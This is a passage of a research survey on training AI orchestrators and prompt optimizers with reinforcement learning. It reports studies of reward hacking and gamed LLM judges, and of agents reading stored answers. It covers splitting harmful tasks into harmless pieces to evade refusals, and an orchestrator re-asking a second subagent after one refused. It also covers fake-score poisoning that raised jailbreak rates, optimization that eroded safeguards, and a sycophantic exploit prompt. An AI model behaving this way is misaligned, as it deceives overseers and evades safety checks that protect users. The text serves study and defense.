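In both failures, the orchestrator earns reward in a way its designers didn't want, but only spurious parallelism is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task. An orchestrator that works alone still has to solve the problem, and sometimes working alone is the better choice. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that subagents tend to help when the parts of a task depend little on one another, while a single agent often does better on tightly connected work. The Kimi Team describes both failures but gives no figures for how often either occurred.

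An orchestrator could earn the finish reward by handing out trivial subtasks. Two other features of the training limit this. Both weights shrink to zero as training proceeds, so by the end only the result counts. The Kimi Team also limits the orchestrator by elapsed steps rather than total steps. Suppose it takes one step to launch three subagents, which then need 4, 6 and 10 steps. The total is 21, but the elapsed count is 11, because the subagents run in parallel and only the slowest matters. Splitting the 10-step job into two 5-step jobs cuts the elapsed count to 7. Launching ten more subagents with nothing useful to do doesn't reduce it.

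On tasks that require searching many sources, the resulting system raised a combined measure of completeness and accuracy from 72.8% to 79.0% and finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. These figures are for the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the extra reward terms.

### Which instruction deserves the credit

Suppose an orchestrator asks one worker to plan a program, another to write it and a third to check it. The planner proposes a bad algorithm, the programmer ignores it, and the final answer is right. GRPO then makes all of the orchestrator's instructions more likely, including the one that led to the bad algorithm. If the checker had instead broken a correct program, GRPO would have made all of the instructions less likely, including the good ones.

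An orchestrator has to learn which of its own decisions mattered, a problem called *credit assignment*. The problem also affects a single long prompt, but an orchestrator's instructions pass through several models before the output is scored, and each model can hide or repair an instruction's effect. The problem remains even when the workers are frozen. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, which runs to May 2026, only two assign credit to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened with a different message.

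Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, address the problem by changing one decision and running the plan again. Their orchestrator writes an entry for each worker that specifies its duty, the capacity of the model that will do the work, and the other workers whose output it receives. Training executes a plan and computes its reward. It then makes one edit: it replaces a tailored duty with a generic one, moves a worker down to a cheaper model, or removes one connection between workers. The edited plan runs on the same task, and the comparison is

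$$\Delta R=R(\text{original plan})-R(\text{edited plan})$$

If the original plan scores 1.2 and the version with a generic duty scores 0.7, $\Delta R$ is 0.5, and training makes the words of the tailored duty more likely. If $\Delta R$ is negative, training favors the generic wording. This adjustment applies only to the edited words, while ordinary GRPO still adjusts the plan as a whole. The method ignores very small differences and caps the influence of very large ones.

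Compared with GRPO alone, the extra comparisons raised accuracy from 83.08% to 84.32% on MMLU, from 93.40% to 94.32% on grade-school mathematics and from 85.43% to 86.22% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. The AQuA percentages match 217 and 219 correct answers out of 254, so the gain there is two questions. Token use changed more, with the workers using 10% to 32% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, weighted here by the size of the model). This is to be expected, because the reward includes a bonus for low token use and a penalty for complicated plans. An instruction can therefore raise the reward by reducing token use, even when it has no effect on the answer.

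A single rerun can also mislead, because a worker may answer the same instruction differently the second time. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects more outcomes for each decision. During training, it keeps everything that happened up to a chosen point, has the orchestrator decide again from there, and runs the rest of the task again. Decisions that share a history are easier to compare than decisions from unrelated attempts. When the researchers replaced this branching with independent attempts, average scores fell from 52.3% to 48.8% in mathematics and from 14.2% to 10.0% on research questions.

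Better credit assignment identifies the instructions that raise the reward, but an unsound instruction can still lead to a right answer. Li, Wang and colleagues found this in *DynaFlow* (2026) while training an orchestrator to imitate a stronger model's plans, without reinforcement learning. They had another language model check 2,257 plans, all of which had produced correct answers, for three faults: stating an unproven claim as a given, steering a verifier toward an expected answer, and failing to pass on information that a later worker needed. Only 712 plans passed.

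Some of the rejected plans may have been fine, since the screener was itself a model. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about rewards based on final answers, because a verifier that has been told what to conclude will not object, whether the answer is right or wrong. Further training on the 712 plans raised overall accuracy from 85.5% to 88.1%, although Li and colleagues note that separating the effect of the screening from that of the additional training would require a comparison with 712 randomly chosen plans.

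### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Workers under a central orchestrator generally can't see the full task, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out, so a mistake in how the orchestrator divides the work affects all of them. Their limited view also weakens refusals. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but if the harm lies in how the pieces of a task fit together, each worker may receive a request it has no reason to refuse.

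Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured how much someone could gain from this. They paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly complies but often lacks the skill. They gave the capable model only the parts of a task that were difficult but harmless in themselves, so it never had to break its rules, and the weaker model did the rest.

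One experiment tested 300 requests for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases. Together they succeeded in 42.7%. The 3.3% came from a test in which the task was divided and Llama handled all the parts, so dividing the task wasn't enough by itself. The gain varied a good deal between pairs. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded in 25.3% of cases alone and only 31.3% with Opus.

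In another experiment, on 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral alone succeeded on 10.8%, Opus alone on at most 1.5%, and Mixtral with help from Opus on 21.5%. GPT-4 judged the results of both experiments, and Claude had generated the requests, so the exact rates may not carry over to real attacks. In a test with image generators, the researchers rated the images themselves, without knowing which system had made each one. For one set of prohibited images, the success rate rose from 2% to 30%.

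A human adversary arranged the division of tasks in these experiments. For the hacking scripts, the weaker model proposed the harmless tasks to send to Opus, but it followed a fixed recipe from the researchers and wasn't trained to divide tasks well. Jones and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to make such misuse more effective, but they didn't test this. The models in their study are several generations old, so the results don't measure current systems. Success rates generally rose when either model was stronger, though, which is a reason to expect the problem to persist.

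Refusals can also disappear when an existing orchestrator divides the work. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examined CoAct-1, a system in which an orchestrator directs other agents that operate a computer. One of these agents always refused the test tasks when it worked alone but almost never refused when the orchestrator instructed it. The researchers then joined all the orchestrator's subtasks for a task into one sequence and gave it to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the published example, Claude followed the steps one by one until it had downloaded and run a malicious script.

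Claude had the complete list of steps in that example, so a partial view can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that breaking a request into small technical instructions removes the user's intent, which would otherwise alert the model to the danger. They also found that when Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. If the first instruction looks routine, later ones may get little scrutiny. Showing each worker the rest of the plan may therefore help less than showing it the user's original request.

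Training could unintentionally make this worse. Under the Conductor's reward, a refusal from the last worker counts as a wrong answer and earns 0.5. If some training tasks provoked refusals, plans that avoided them would score higher, and GRPO would reinforce those plans even if the refusals had been justified. This is inferred from the reward rather than observed. The Conductor was trained on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where refusals are probably rare. Nielsen and colleagues write that they foresee no security issues specific to their method, and they don't report testing whether their workers refuse less often under the Conductor's instructions than when given the same request directly.

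Such a test would be easy for a company that runs its own orchestrator, because it can record the request, the plan and every worker's reply. The misuse that Jones and colleagues studied is harder to detect. An adversary can run the weaker model on a private computer, so the provider of the capable model sees only a series of harmless questions.

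## Prompts that raise the score without doing the task

A reward is a measurement, so it can be wrong. A program that checks a refund by comparing a store's database with the correct end state will rarely make a mistake, but a language model that grades written explanations can go wrong in many more ways. Each score is a single number, so training treats a high score caused by a grading error the same as one caused by better work.

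### True reward and proxy reward

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives definitions that fit a model working under a prompt $p$. In simplified notation:

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}[R(x,y)]\qquad \hat J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}[\hat R(x,y)]\qquad g(p)=\hat J(p)-J(p)$$

Here $x$ is a task and $y$ is the frozen model's reply to it under the prompt. $R$ is the score the reply deserves, given what the designers want, and $\hat R$ is the score it gets. The average deserved score, $J$, is the *true reward*. The average actual score, $\hat J$, is the *proxy reward*, and $g$ is the gap between them. Training uses only $\hat J$. Nobody can compute $J$ exactly, so researchers estimate it with a separate check, such as an expert's review of new cases.

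Suppose a model looks for faults in contracts, and a judge passes or fails each of its answers. One new prompt explains how to find the faults. Another makes the model use a phrase that the judge happens to like. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Prompt | Accuracy ($J$) | Pass rate ($\hat J$) | Gap ($g$) | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.98 |
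| Better method | 65% | 65% | 0 | −0.39 |
| Favorite phrase | 60% | 80% | 20 points | +1.37 |

A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt will keep the one with the favorite phrase. Given these three prompts as a group, GRPO makes the favorite phrase more likely and the better method less likely, even though only the better method improved the work.

Errors in the score do harm only when they favor some prompts over others. If the judge's scores were all 20 points too high, the ranking would stay the same, and GRPO would cancel the excess when it subtracts the group's average. An accuracy reward can also favor the wrong prompts if the designers care about something it doesn't measure, such as the honest doubt that one of RLPE's prompts suppressed.

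### A judge that rewarded vocabulary

Something similar happened in a commercial system. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of automatic prompt optimization for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In the compliance tasks, a model reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a rule, quotes the offending words and explains the problem. Human reviewers had already done the same for each clause. A program checked the model's decision and quotation, and a language-model judge checked whether its explanation meant the same as the reviewer's.

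The judge gave too much weight to certain standard terms. A second model revised the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model writing them was no more precise at finding defects. The earlier revisions had given no sign of the judge's preference.

The exact size of the jump is uncertain because each pass rate comes from a single run and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The two percentages may not cover the same cases, since they fit 3 out of 13 and 12 out of 15, for example. The model that revised the prompt was untrained, but a policy trained with GRPO could arrive at the same trick without any insight into the judge. If a few of its samples used the favored terms, training could reinforce them.

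Other scoring errors also misdirected the optimizer. In one case, a data bug labeled an agreement compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The model correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge marked this wrong, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

In an early prototype, the optimizer was revising the prompt of a model that rates code from 1 to 5 and replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then produced text that the software couldn't parse, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the model's inflated 4s and 5s had been. The system promoted the prompt without the rubric, and nobody noticed the mistake until a human audit.

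Rewriting the judge's instructions did little to solve the problem. Wahi spent four rounds refining the rubric of the code-rating judge, but its exact agreement with the reference scores stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same rubric, then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Another model produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 codebases, so these figures partly measure agreement with that model as well as with people.

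### Why limiting edits does not limit behavior

Wahi's system normally allowed each revision to change at most two instructions and add one example. Six revisions still passed all the automatic checks and a review by another language model but lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%.

A limit on edits controls how much the text changes, but the gap depends on how much the frozen model's replies change. A one-line instruction to use a certain phrase can alter every reply, while a page of background may alter none. Many small edits can also add up to a large one. Wahi's framework paper, which reports no new experiments on language models, makes the point with a standard inequality:

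$$|g(p)-g(p_0)|\le M\sqrt{d/2}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting prompt, and $d$ is the KL divergence between the replies under the two prompts, which measures how far the model's behavior has moved. $M$ is the width of the range of possible scoring errors. With pass-or-fail grading, the error on a reply is −1, 0 or +1, so $M$ is 2. The formula does not include the number of edits. In the invented example, the gap grew by 0.2. Under the formula, it can grow that much once $d$ reaches 0.02, a very small change in behavior.

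Keeping $d$ small doesn't guarantee safety either. Wahi gives the example of a model that produces three replies equally often. All three are worthless, but the judge gives full marks to the second, so the gap starts at 0.33. Raising the first reply's share to 70% changes the model's behavior a lot ($d$ = 0.28) but cuts the gap to 0.15. Raising the second reply's share to 40% instead barely changes the behavior ($d$ = 0.013) but widens the gap to 0.40.

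The KL penalty that some researchers apply to the prompt writer offers only weak protection. In principle it limits the frozen model's behavior, because the replies, averaged over all prompts, can't drift further than the prompts do. But with pass-or-fail grading, the formula sets no limit once the drift $d$ reaches 2. A prompt writer drifts that far if it always chooses one word that the starting model would have chosen one time in eight.

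### Counting prompt hacks

In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), who also developed RLPE, tried to count how often optimizers exploit the scoring. They use the term *prompt hacking* for a prompt that adds restrictions the task doesn't require, to make a passing score more likely.

Researchers collected 148 writing requests with rules a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. GPT-4o had failed each request at least once in 20 attempts. TextGrad and their own method, PrefPO, then rewrote each request so that GPT-4o would pass more reliably. In PrefPO, one model compares the replies to two prompts without seeing the prompts, and another model revises the prompt that lost. TextGrad changed one request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65. Other rewrites banned words the original request allowed.

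GPT-4.1, which judged whether prompts were hacking, flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized requests, including one that only asked for a reply in English. The difference between the two methods is therefore better evidence than either rate alone. No person checked the flags, and the researchers were evaluating their own method.

TextGrad's additional hacking barely improved its results. GPT-4o passed all 20 trials on 84.5% of the requests with TextGrad's prompts and on 82.4% with PrefPO's, a difference well within the margin of error. A version of PrefPO told to make only minimal changes had fewer flagged prompts (31%), but with its prompts GPT-4o passed all 20 trials on only 75.7% of the requests.

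Most of these hacks are milder than the vocabulary trick in Wahi's system. A story of exactly 65 sentences still satisfies a request for at least 50. If the hack makes the story worse, it does so in ways that the program doesn't check, such as making it longer than it needs to be.

The optimized prompts were also bloated. TextGrad's averaged 14.7 times the length of the original requests, and PrefPO's averaged 4.7 times. One example prompt in the paper states the same word limit in four different ways. On a separate set of reasoning tasks, 34% of the text in prompts from MIPROv2, another search method, was repetitive, compared with 1.4% for PrefPO. Some of that repetition may come from the worked examples MIPROv2 puts in its prompts.

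### Requirements that the score leaves out

Optimizing a prompt for a score doesn't necessarily damage everything the score doesn't measure. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) fixed their hypotheses and tests before the main experiments, which left less room to pick favorable results afterward. Their starting prompt gave Claude Haiku 4.5 four rules for answering questions: reply only in JSON, a structured data format; cite the paragraphs used; say so when the text doesn't contain the answer; and keep answers to 20 words. The optimizers GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad then revised the prompt to increase the number of correct answers, with no reward for following the rules.

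On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points and citation failures rose by 11 to 42 points. Nearly all of the increase in citation failures, which resembled the damage Han and Kim had predicted, came from replies that were cut off. The new prompts led the model to reason before answering, and a 200-token limit ended 14% to 47% of its replies before any answer appeared. The scoring program counted each of those replies as a citation failure.

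When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose further and citations were slightly better than under the starting prompt. But depending on the optimizer, 26% to 62% of the model's replies still broke the JSON-only rule by beginning with reasoning, compared with 2.7% under the starting prompt. The key wording of the rules remained in 61 of 63 cases, so a reviewer who only checked that the JSON rule was still in the prompt would have missed the change in behavior. Each optimizer run tried at most ten prompts, so longer optimization might do more damage.

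### Tampering with the queries or the scores

Someone can also corrupt the scoring on purpose. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who can't see or change the model's weights or the optimizer's code, but can submit queries that the optimizer learns from. Some can also alter the scores. A company might be exposed to such attacks if it improves a chatbot's prompt using customer requests that its staff can't read for privacy reasons, or if it buys its scores from an outside service.

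The researchers used TextGrad to revise a chatbot's standing instructions over 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as both the chatbot and the optimizer. The instructions began as one sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant. In all but one experiment, every training query was a harmful request from HarmBench, a standard safety test. After each step, the researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of 300 other harmful requests that the chatbot fulfilled. The table gives this rate in percent at the start and at the worst later step. Because of rounding, some increases differ by a point from the gap between the two rates shown.

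| Score given to the optimizer | Fake scores in the queries | Start | Worst step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | No | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Helpfulness, from a scoring model that gives less weight to safety | No | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Correctness | No | 8 | 27 | 18 |
| Harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | No | 7 | 54 | 48 |
| Helpfulness | Yes | 7 | 30 | 23 |
| Correctness | Yes | 8 | 56 | 48 |
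| Helpfulness, with 90% mostly harmless queries | Yes | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Helpfulness, with the defense | Yes | 7 | 15 | 7 |

Harmful queries alone did not make the chatbot less safe under the first helpfulness score. After the first batch, the optimizer added instructions to put safety first, even though its stated goal was only helpfulness. Without fake scores, the largest increase came when the attacker replaced the real score with a measure of harm.

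The fake-score attack requires no access to the real score. The attacker adds a fake rating to each query, high for requests likely to produce a harmful reply and low for the others. TextGrad's optimizer reads queries and scores together as text, so it can mistake the fake rating for a real one. The defense puts markers around each query to show where it ends and the real feedback begins. This cut the increase from 23 points to 7 without lowering the average helpfulness score. An attacker who knew about the markers might imitate them, and Zhao and colleagues don't report testing that.

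Training with GRPO blocks part of this attack, because the reward enters the calculation as a number and the policy can't misread it. A fake rating could still work if the judge is a language model that reads the query. Replacing the real score would be at least as dangerous as with TextGrad, since GRPO reinforces whatever outputs get higher scores.

### Whether ordinary rewards lead to jailbreaks

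In two rows of Zhao and colleagues' table, the chatbot became less safe even though nobody had tampered with any scores. This raises the question of whether a policy rewarded only for ordinary task success might learn to write prompts that bypass a frozen model's safety training. A limited search found no experiment that trained such a policy and then tested whether its prompts did this, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from prompt search.

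When the score was correctness, the chatbot went from fulfilling 8% of harmful requests to 27% at the worst of 50 steps. Refusals probably earn little for correctness, so instructions that discouraged refusing would have scored better. But the training queries were all harmful requests, which would not happen in an ordinary task. A developer who stopped at a typical step would also see a smaller increase.

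Liu and Long (2026) tested more ordinary work in *Masked Erosion*. Their assistant uses apps such as email and shopping on a user's behalf, with notes that contain login details. In some tasks, the note for the relevant app holds another person's working login, which the assistant doesn't need. The starting prompt had four overlapping safeguards against using it. GEPA revised the prompt in three separate runs, with task success as the only score.

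All three final prompts kept the rules about logins word for word, and the DeepSeek model used during optimization never misused a login with any of them. But two of the prompts had gained an instruction to log in with the stored details whenever needed. When So and colleagues gave these two prompts to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, it misused another person's login in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original prompt. A reward for ordinary work had produced an instruction that conflicted with a safety rule in the same prompt. Three optimization runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the result isn't a jailbreak, because no model was persuaded to do something it had first refused.

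In about fifty rounds of optimization, the automatic checks in Wahi's production system blocked three risky revisions that told the model to read files or run commands. In early tests of the system, agents that could read files had found stored answers and scored 47 out of 47, while the same agent without file access scored 68.1%.

The reason to expect jailbreaks is that safety behavior sometimes lowers reward. So and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated service that deletes outdated data. When the agent had only three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards in its prompt and 100% with none. They then proposed deleting safeguards one at a time and kept only the deletions that passed a statistical test for improved task success. Seven of twelve runs still ended with the data unprotected, because the deletions did improve task success.

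Refusals can lower the reward in the same way. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and a policy that finds wording to overcome these mistaken refusals will score higher. The same wording might also overcome justified refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies a similar effect in fine-tuning by training a model to answer harmless requests it had refused and testing when the change carries over to harmful ones. The comparison is loose, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and prompting doesn't.

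Ordinary optimizers can find such wording when someone directs them to. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) used standard prompt optimizers for red-teaming, and the average danger score of the replies rose for every model tested. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose sevenfold from a low baseline of 0.046.

An orchestrator may be able to get risky tasks done without persuasive wording, by splitting them into small steps or asking a different subagent. In one experiment in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, an orchestrator had to delegate 80 risky tasks in pieces of different sizes. It blocked 15 of them when it had to describe the whole job in one instruction, but only 5 when it had to hand over very small steps. In an attack scenario staged for *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), one subagent refused to make a risky change to a system file, and the orchestrator asked another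 to make it. Neither experiment trained the orchestrator, but a reward for finished tasks would favor both workarounds.

One argument against this concern is that the training tasks rarely provoke refusals, so a policy has few chances to learn to avoid them. A well-designed reward can also penalize prompts that override a justified refusal. In the retail benchmark, leaving an order unchanged is sometimes the correct result, so a prompt that pushed the model to cancel the order anyway would lose reward.

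The prompt writer's own safety training may also help. Training can reinforce only the prompts the writer produces, so if it seldom proposes jailbreaks, they will seldom be reinforced. Prompt writers trained on ordinary rewards also tend to learn mundane advice, such as the file-search command that Asawa and colleagues' bug-fixing adviser recommended.

The disagreement is largely about how often the training tasks provoke refusals, and whether the reward treats a justified refusal as a failure. Researchers could test this directly by training one policy on harmless tasks that the frozen model sometimes refuses and another on tasks it never refuses. They would then combine each policy's prompts with a standard set of harmful requests and count the refusals. Repeating the test with prompts from the untrained policy would show how much of any change came from the training.

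## Whether people can read optimized prompts

A developer reviewing an assistant's prompt can delete a line they object to, such as an instruction to log in with stored details whenever needed. This review works only if a person can understand the prompt, and early prompts produced by reinforcement learning were often unintelligible.

### The gibberish of RLPrompt

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a policy to write prompts for RoBERTa and GPT-2, two older families of language models. These models fill in a missing word or continue a text, and they were not trained to follow instructions. To classify a movie review, software placed the prompt and a blank after the review, then checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "great" or "terrible" for the blank. The handwritten prompt for this task was "It was".

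Deng and colleagues built the policy on distilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million parameters. They inserted a layer with 3.1 million parameters and trained only that layer. The policy generated prompts of two or five tokens, one token at a time.

The reward for each labeled review depended on how strongly the frozen model preferred the right label:

$$\text{gap}=P(\text{correct label})-P(\text{likeliest wrong label})$$

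The reward was 200 times the gap if the model chose correctly. If it chose wrongly, the gap was negative and was multiplied by 180 instead. Suppose a review is positive and the model gives "great" a probability of 0.7 and "terrible" 0.3. The gap is 0.4 and the reward is 80. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the gap is −0.2 and the reward is −36. Deng and colleagues avoided rewarding the correct label's probability alone, because the policy might then have found a prompt that made one label very likely for every review. They gave no reward for prompts that were grammatical or made sense.

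The five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven datasets, with RoBERTa-large as the frozen model and 16 training examples per label. Handwritten prompts averaged 68.6%, and fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on the same examples gave 69.5%. One prompt for sorting news stories by topic, "imentariesariesaryary", reached about 80% accuracy.

Some of the learned words make sense in context. The policy often chose intensifiers such as "Absolutely" and "downright" for reviews, and "Absolutely" fits naturally before "great" or "terrible". When Deng and colleagues used "Absolutely" alone as the prompt, RoBERTa-large classified 91.7% of the reviews correctly.

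The researchers also took two-token prompts trained on one model and used them with other models. The table gives the percentage of movie reviews that each model classified correctly. Guessing would get about 50%.

| Prompt trained on | Small RoBERTa | RoBERTa-large | Small GPT-2 | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small RoBERTa | 78.5 | 77.2 | 65.5 | 59.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.8 | 90.7 | 68.8 | 78.8 |
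| Small GPT-2 | 73.1 | 82.5 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.0 | 87.8 | 65.5 | 88.1 |

Prompts trained on GPT-2 large worked almost as well on RoBERTa-large as RoBERTa-large's own prompts did, although the two models were trained to predict text in different ways. But prompts from the small RoBERTa did little better than guessing on GPT-2 large, and prompts from the large models lost much of their effect on the small ones. Even so, an odd-looking prompt can evidently exploit something that several models share.

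### Unreadable copies of readable prompts

Later work produced similar text for models that do follow instructions. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started with an ordinary prompt and looked for a garbled one with the same effect. For the main comparison, they had Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, write 100 replies to the ordinary prompt. They then searched for the prompt $p$ under which those replies were most probable:

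$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\log P(d_i\mid p)$$

Here $d_i$ is one of the replies, and $P(d_i\mid p)$ is the probability that the model would write it in response to $p$. Maximizing this sum is equivalent to minimizing an estimate of the KL divergence between the replies to the two prompts.

The search used an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses the model's gradients to identify promising token swaps, tries some of them and keeps the best. GCG requires access to the model's weights but doesn't train a policy. The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt.

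An optimized version of the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil." was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". GPT-4, trying to infer the original prompt from the replies, guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" The garbled version had a KL divergence from the original of 3.7, compared with 19.4 for GPT-4's guess. Over 100 prompts, the garbled version was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess about 92% of the time. However, someone who knew the original could probably have written a closer paraphrase in plain English than GPT-4 did.

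The garbled prompts often worked on other models too. Melamed and colleagues sent 100 of them to each model and had GPT-4 rate whether the reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro's replies got the top rating 75 times, GPT-4's 62 times and Claude 3 Haiku's 36 times.

A capable model could guess some of these requests from surviving words such as "aerate soil". To test whether the other tokens mattered, the researchers replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown token. This generally changed a model's behavior more with a garbled prompt than with the original, so at least some of the apparent nonsense had an effect. The experiment doesn't show how much those tokens contribute when a prompt is used on a different model.

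Few developers now want such prompts for ordinary work. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), a follow-up study, calls that goal "somewhat obsolete" because newer models respond so well to natural language. Attackers may still find them useful. Melamed and colleagues warn that someone could hide a harmful request in one, and they suggest paraphrasing incoming prompts or filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability. Such a filter wouldn't catch a harmful prompt in fluent English.

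### What keeps prompts in plain language

Whether people can read an optimized prompt depends largely on what the search changes at each step. GCG swaps individual tokens and keeps a swap that ruins the grammar if it improves the score. RLPrompt's policy drew each token from the 256 to which it gave the highest probability, so many of its samples were probably nonsense from the start. GEPA and TextGrad use a capable language model to rewrite an instruction, so every candidate is text that such a model would write. Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA to use what that model has already learned about language.

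The starting model also matters, because a modern chat model mostly samples ordinary sentences. RLPE and the Conductor were trained without a KL penalty, and their published prompts are still in clear English. But they trained for only 50 and 200 steps respectively, while RLPrompt's classification policies trained for 6,000 to 12,000. Much longer training could move a modern policy's wording further from ordinary English if odd wording scored better.

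Designers can also favor ordinary text directly. Melamed and colleagues tried adding a fluency term to their search, which in simplified notation then maximized

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(d_i\mid p)+\gamma\log P(p)$$

where $n$ is the number of replies, $P(p)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the prompt itself, and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. The resulting prompts had fewer strange tokens but usually matched the original's effect less well. They beat the prompts from the plain search in about 30% of cases. In a separate test, the researchers removed some 15,000 tokens that didn't occur in a body of English text, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The prompts then had fewer odd characters and worked about equally well.

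Deng and colleagues saw a larger drop in performance when they limited their policy to the 20 tokens that GPT-2 gave the highest probability at each point. The frozen model, GPT-2-xl, had to rewrite negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa. One prompt from the unrestricted policy was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", while one from the restricted policy was "I love my life (". The restriction cut the prompts' average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 254,000 to 82. But the combined score for keeping the content, changing the sentiment and writing fluently fell from 61.4 to 46.7.

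Plain English can work as well as gibberish, but the policy had only five tokens, too few for a full instruction. Deng and colleagues also tested three longer prompts written by people. These had much the same meaning but scored 62.3, 50.5 and 47.4. The best one, which matched the gibberish, introduced the result as "a rewrite of the text, which is more" positive or negative.

A KL penalty works much like a fluency term, because a chat model gives gibberish a very low probability. Neither measures whether a prompt is open about its purpose. A misleading sentence gets no larger a penalty than an honest one if the starting model is equally likely to write both.

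### Prompts that describe the exploit

Fluent prompts could therefore still hide a reward hack. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested whether they do in three training environments built with deliberate flaws in the reward.

| Environment | Task | What the flawed reward favors |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint pointing to a wrong answer | Following the hint when there is one |
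| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users who hold false or speculative beliefs | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, and correcting skeptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, as in ROCK, ROLL, DICE, then criticize the result | Insisting that every link is sound, because a language-model judge reads the criticism before it scores the links |

In each environment, the researchers improved a model either by revising its prompt with GEPA or by changing its own weights with reinforcement learning. They then compared versions that exploited the reward about equally often. They checked whether the GEPA prompts described the exploit, and whether the models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it in the reasoning they wrote before answering.

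A "significant majority" of the GEPA prompts that led to frequent hacking described the hack. At similar rates of hacking, the hack appeared less consistently in the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. This held in all three environments.

The published prompt from Targeted Sycophancy states its strategy openly. It begins by describing a style that "pivots entirely based on the user's history of trust or skepticism", then tells the model to search its stored memories of the user. Someone who consults doctors or checks facts counts as a "Skeptic", and the model should recommend therapy and tell that person that no scientific evidence supports the suspicion. Someone who follows advice without review counts as a "Believer", and the model should confirm the suspicion, cite covert surveillance or quantum mechanics, and recommend encryption or shielding.

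A reviewer would be able to see what is wrong without knowing the reward. The reasoning of the models trained by reinforcement learning was much less helpful. These models only sometimes stated that they didn't share the user's belief, and they very rarely mentioned treating people differently based on how much they trusted AI.

GEPA's optimizer is given information about which replies earned high rewards, but it can pass this on to the frozen model only through the prompt. The easiest way to do that is usually an explicit instruction. Reinforcement learning can instead store a strategy in a model's weights, so the model can apply it without writing it down.

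Biddulph and Carroll's choice of environments favors prompts in this comparison, because a model can exploit the reward in them without reasoning about it first. They note that hacks in coding tasks, by contrast, are usually visible in a model's reasoning because they take planning. Prompts also have an advantage that doesn't depend on the choice of environment. If a prompt contains a strategy for a rare kind of user, anyone can read it there, whereas the strategy would show up in a model's reasoning only when such a user came along.

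*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) also describes GEPA prompts that revealed a learned strategy. Agents had a designated way to query for information, but the optimized prompts for two Qwen models contained rules for predicting the information they needed from visible features of the task, so that the agents could succeed without relying on the query. GEPA's feedback had never included the label that marked a case as unsafe. Anyone reading the prompts could see which features the rules used.

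### Removing the offending lines

Because the strategy is in the text, someone can delete the instructions that exploit the reward and keep the rest. Biddulph and Carroll call this *prompt sanitization*. In their experiments, a language model did the editing.

Sanitized prompts generally produced less hacking. The proxy reward fell and the true reward rose, as one would expect if the deleted lines had earned points without improving the work. The remaining instructions could still help, for example by explaining how to structure a reply.

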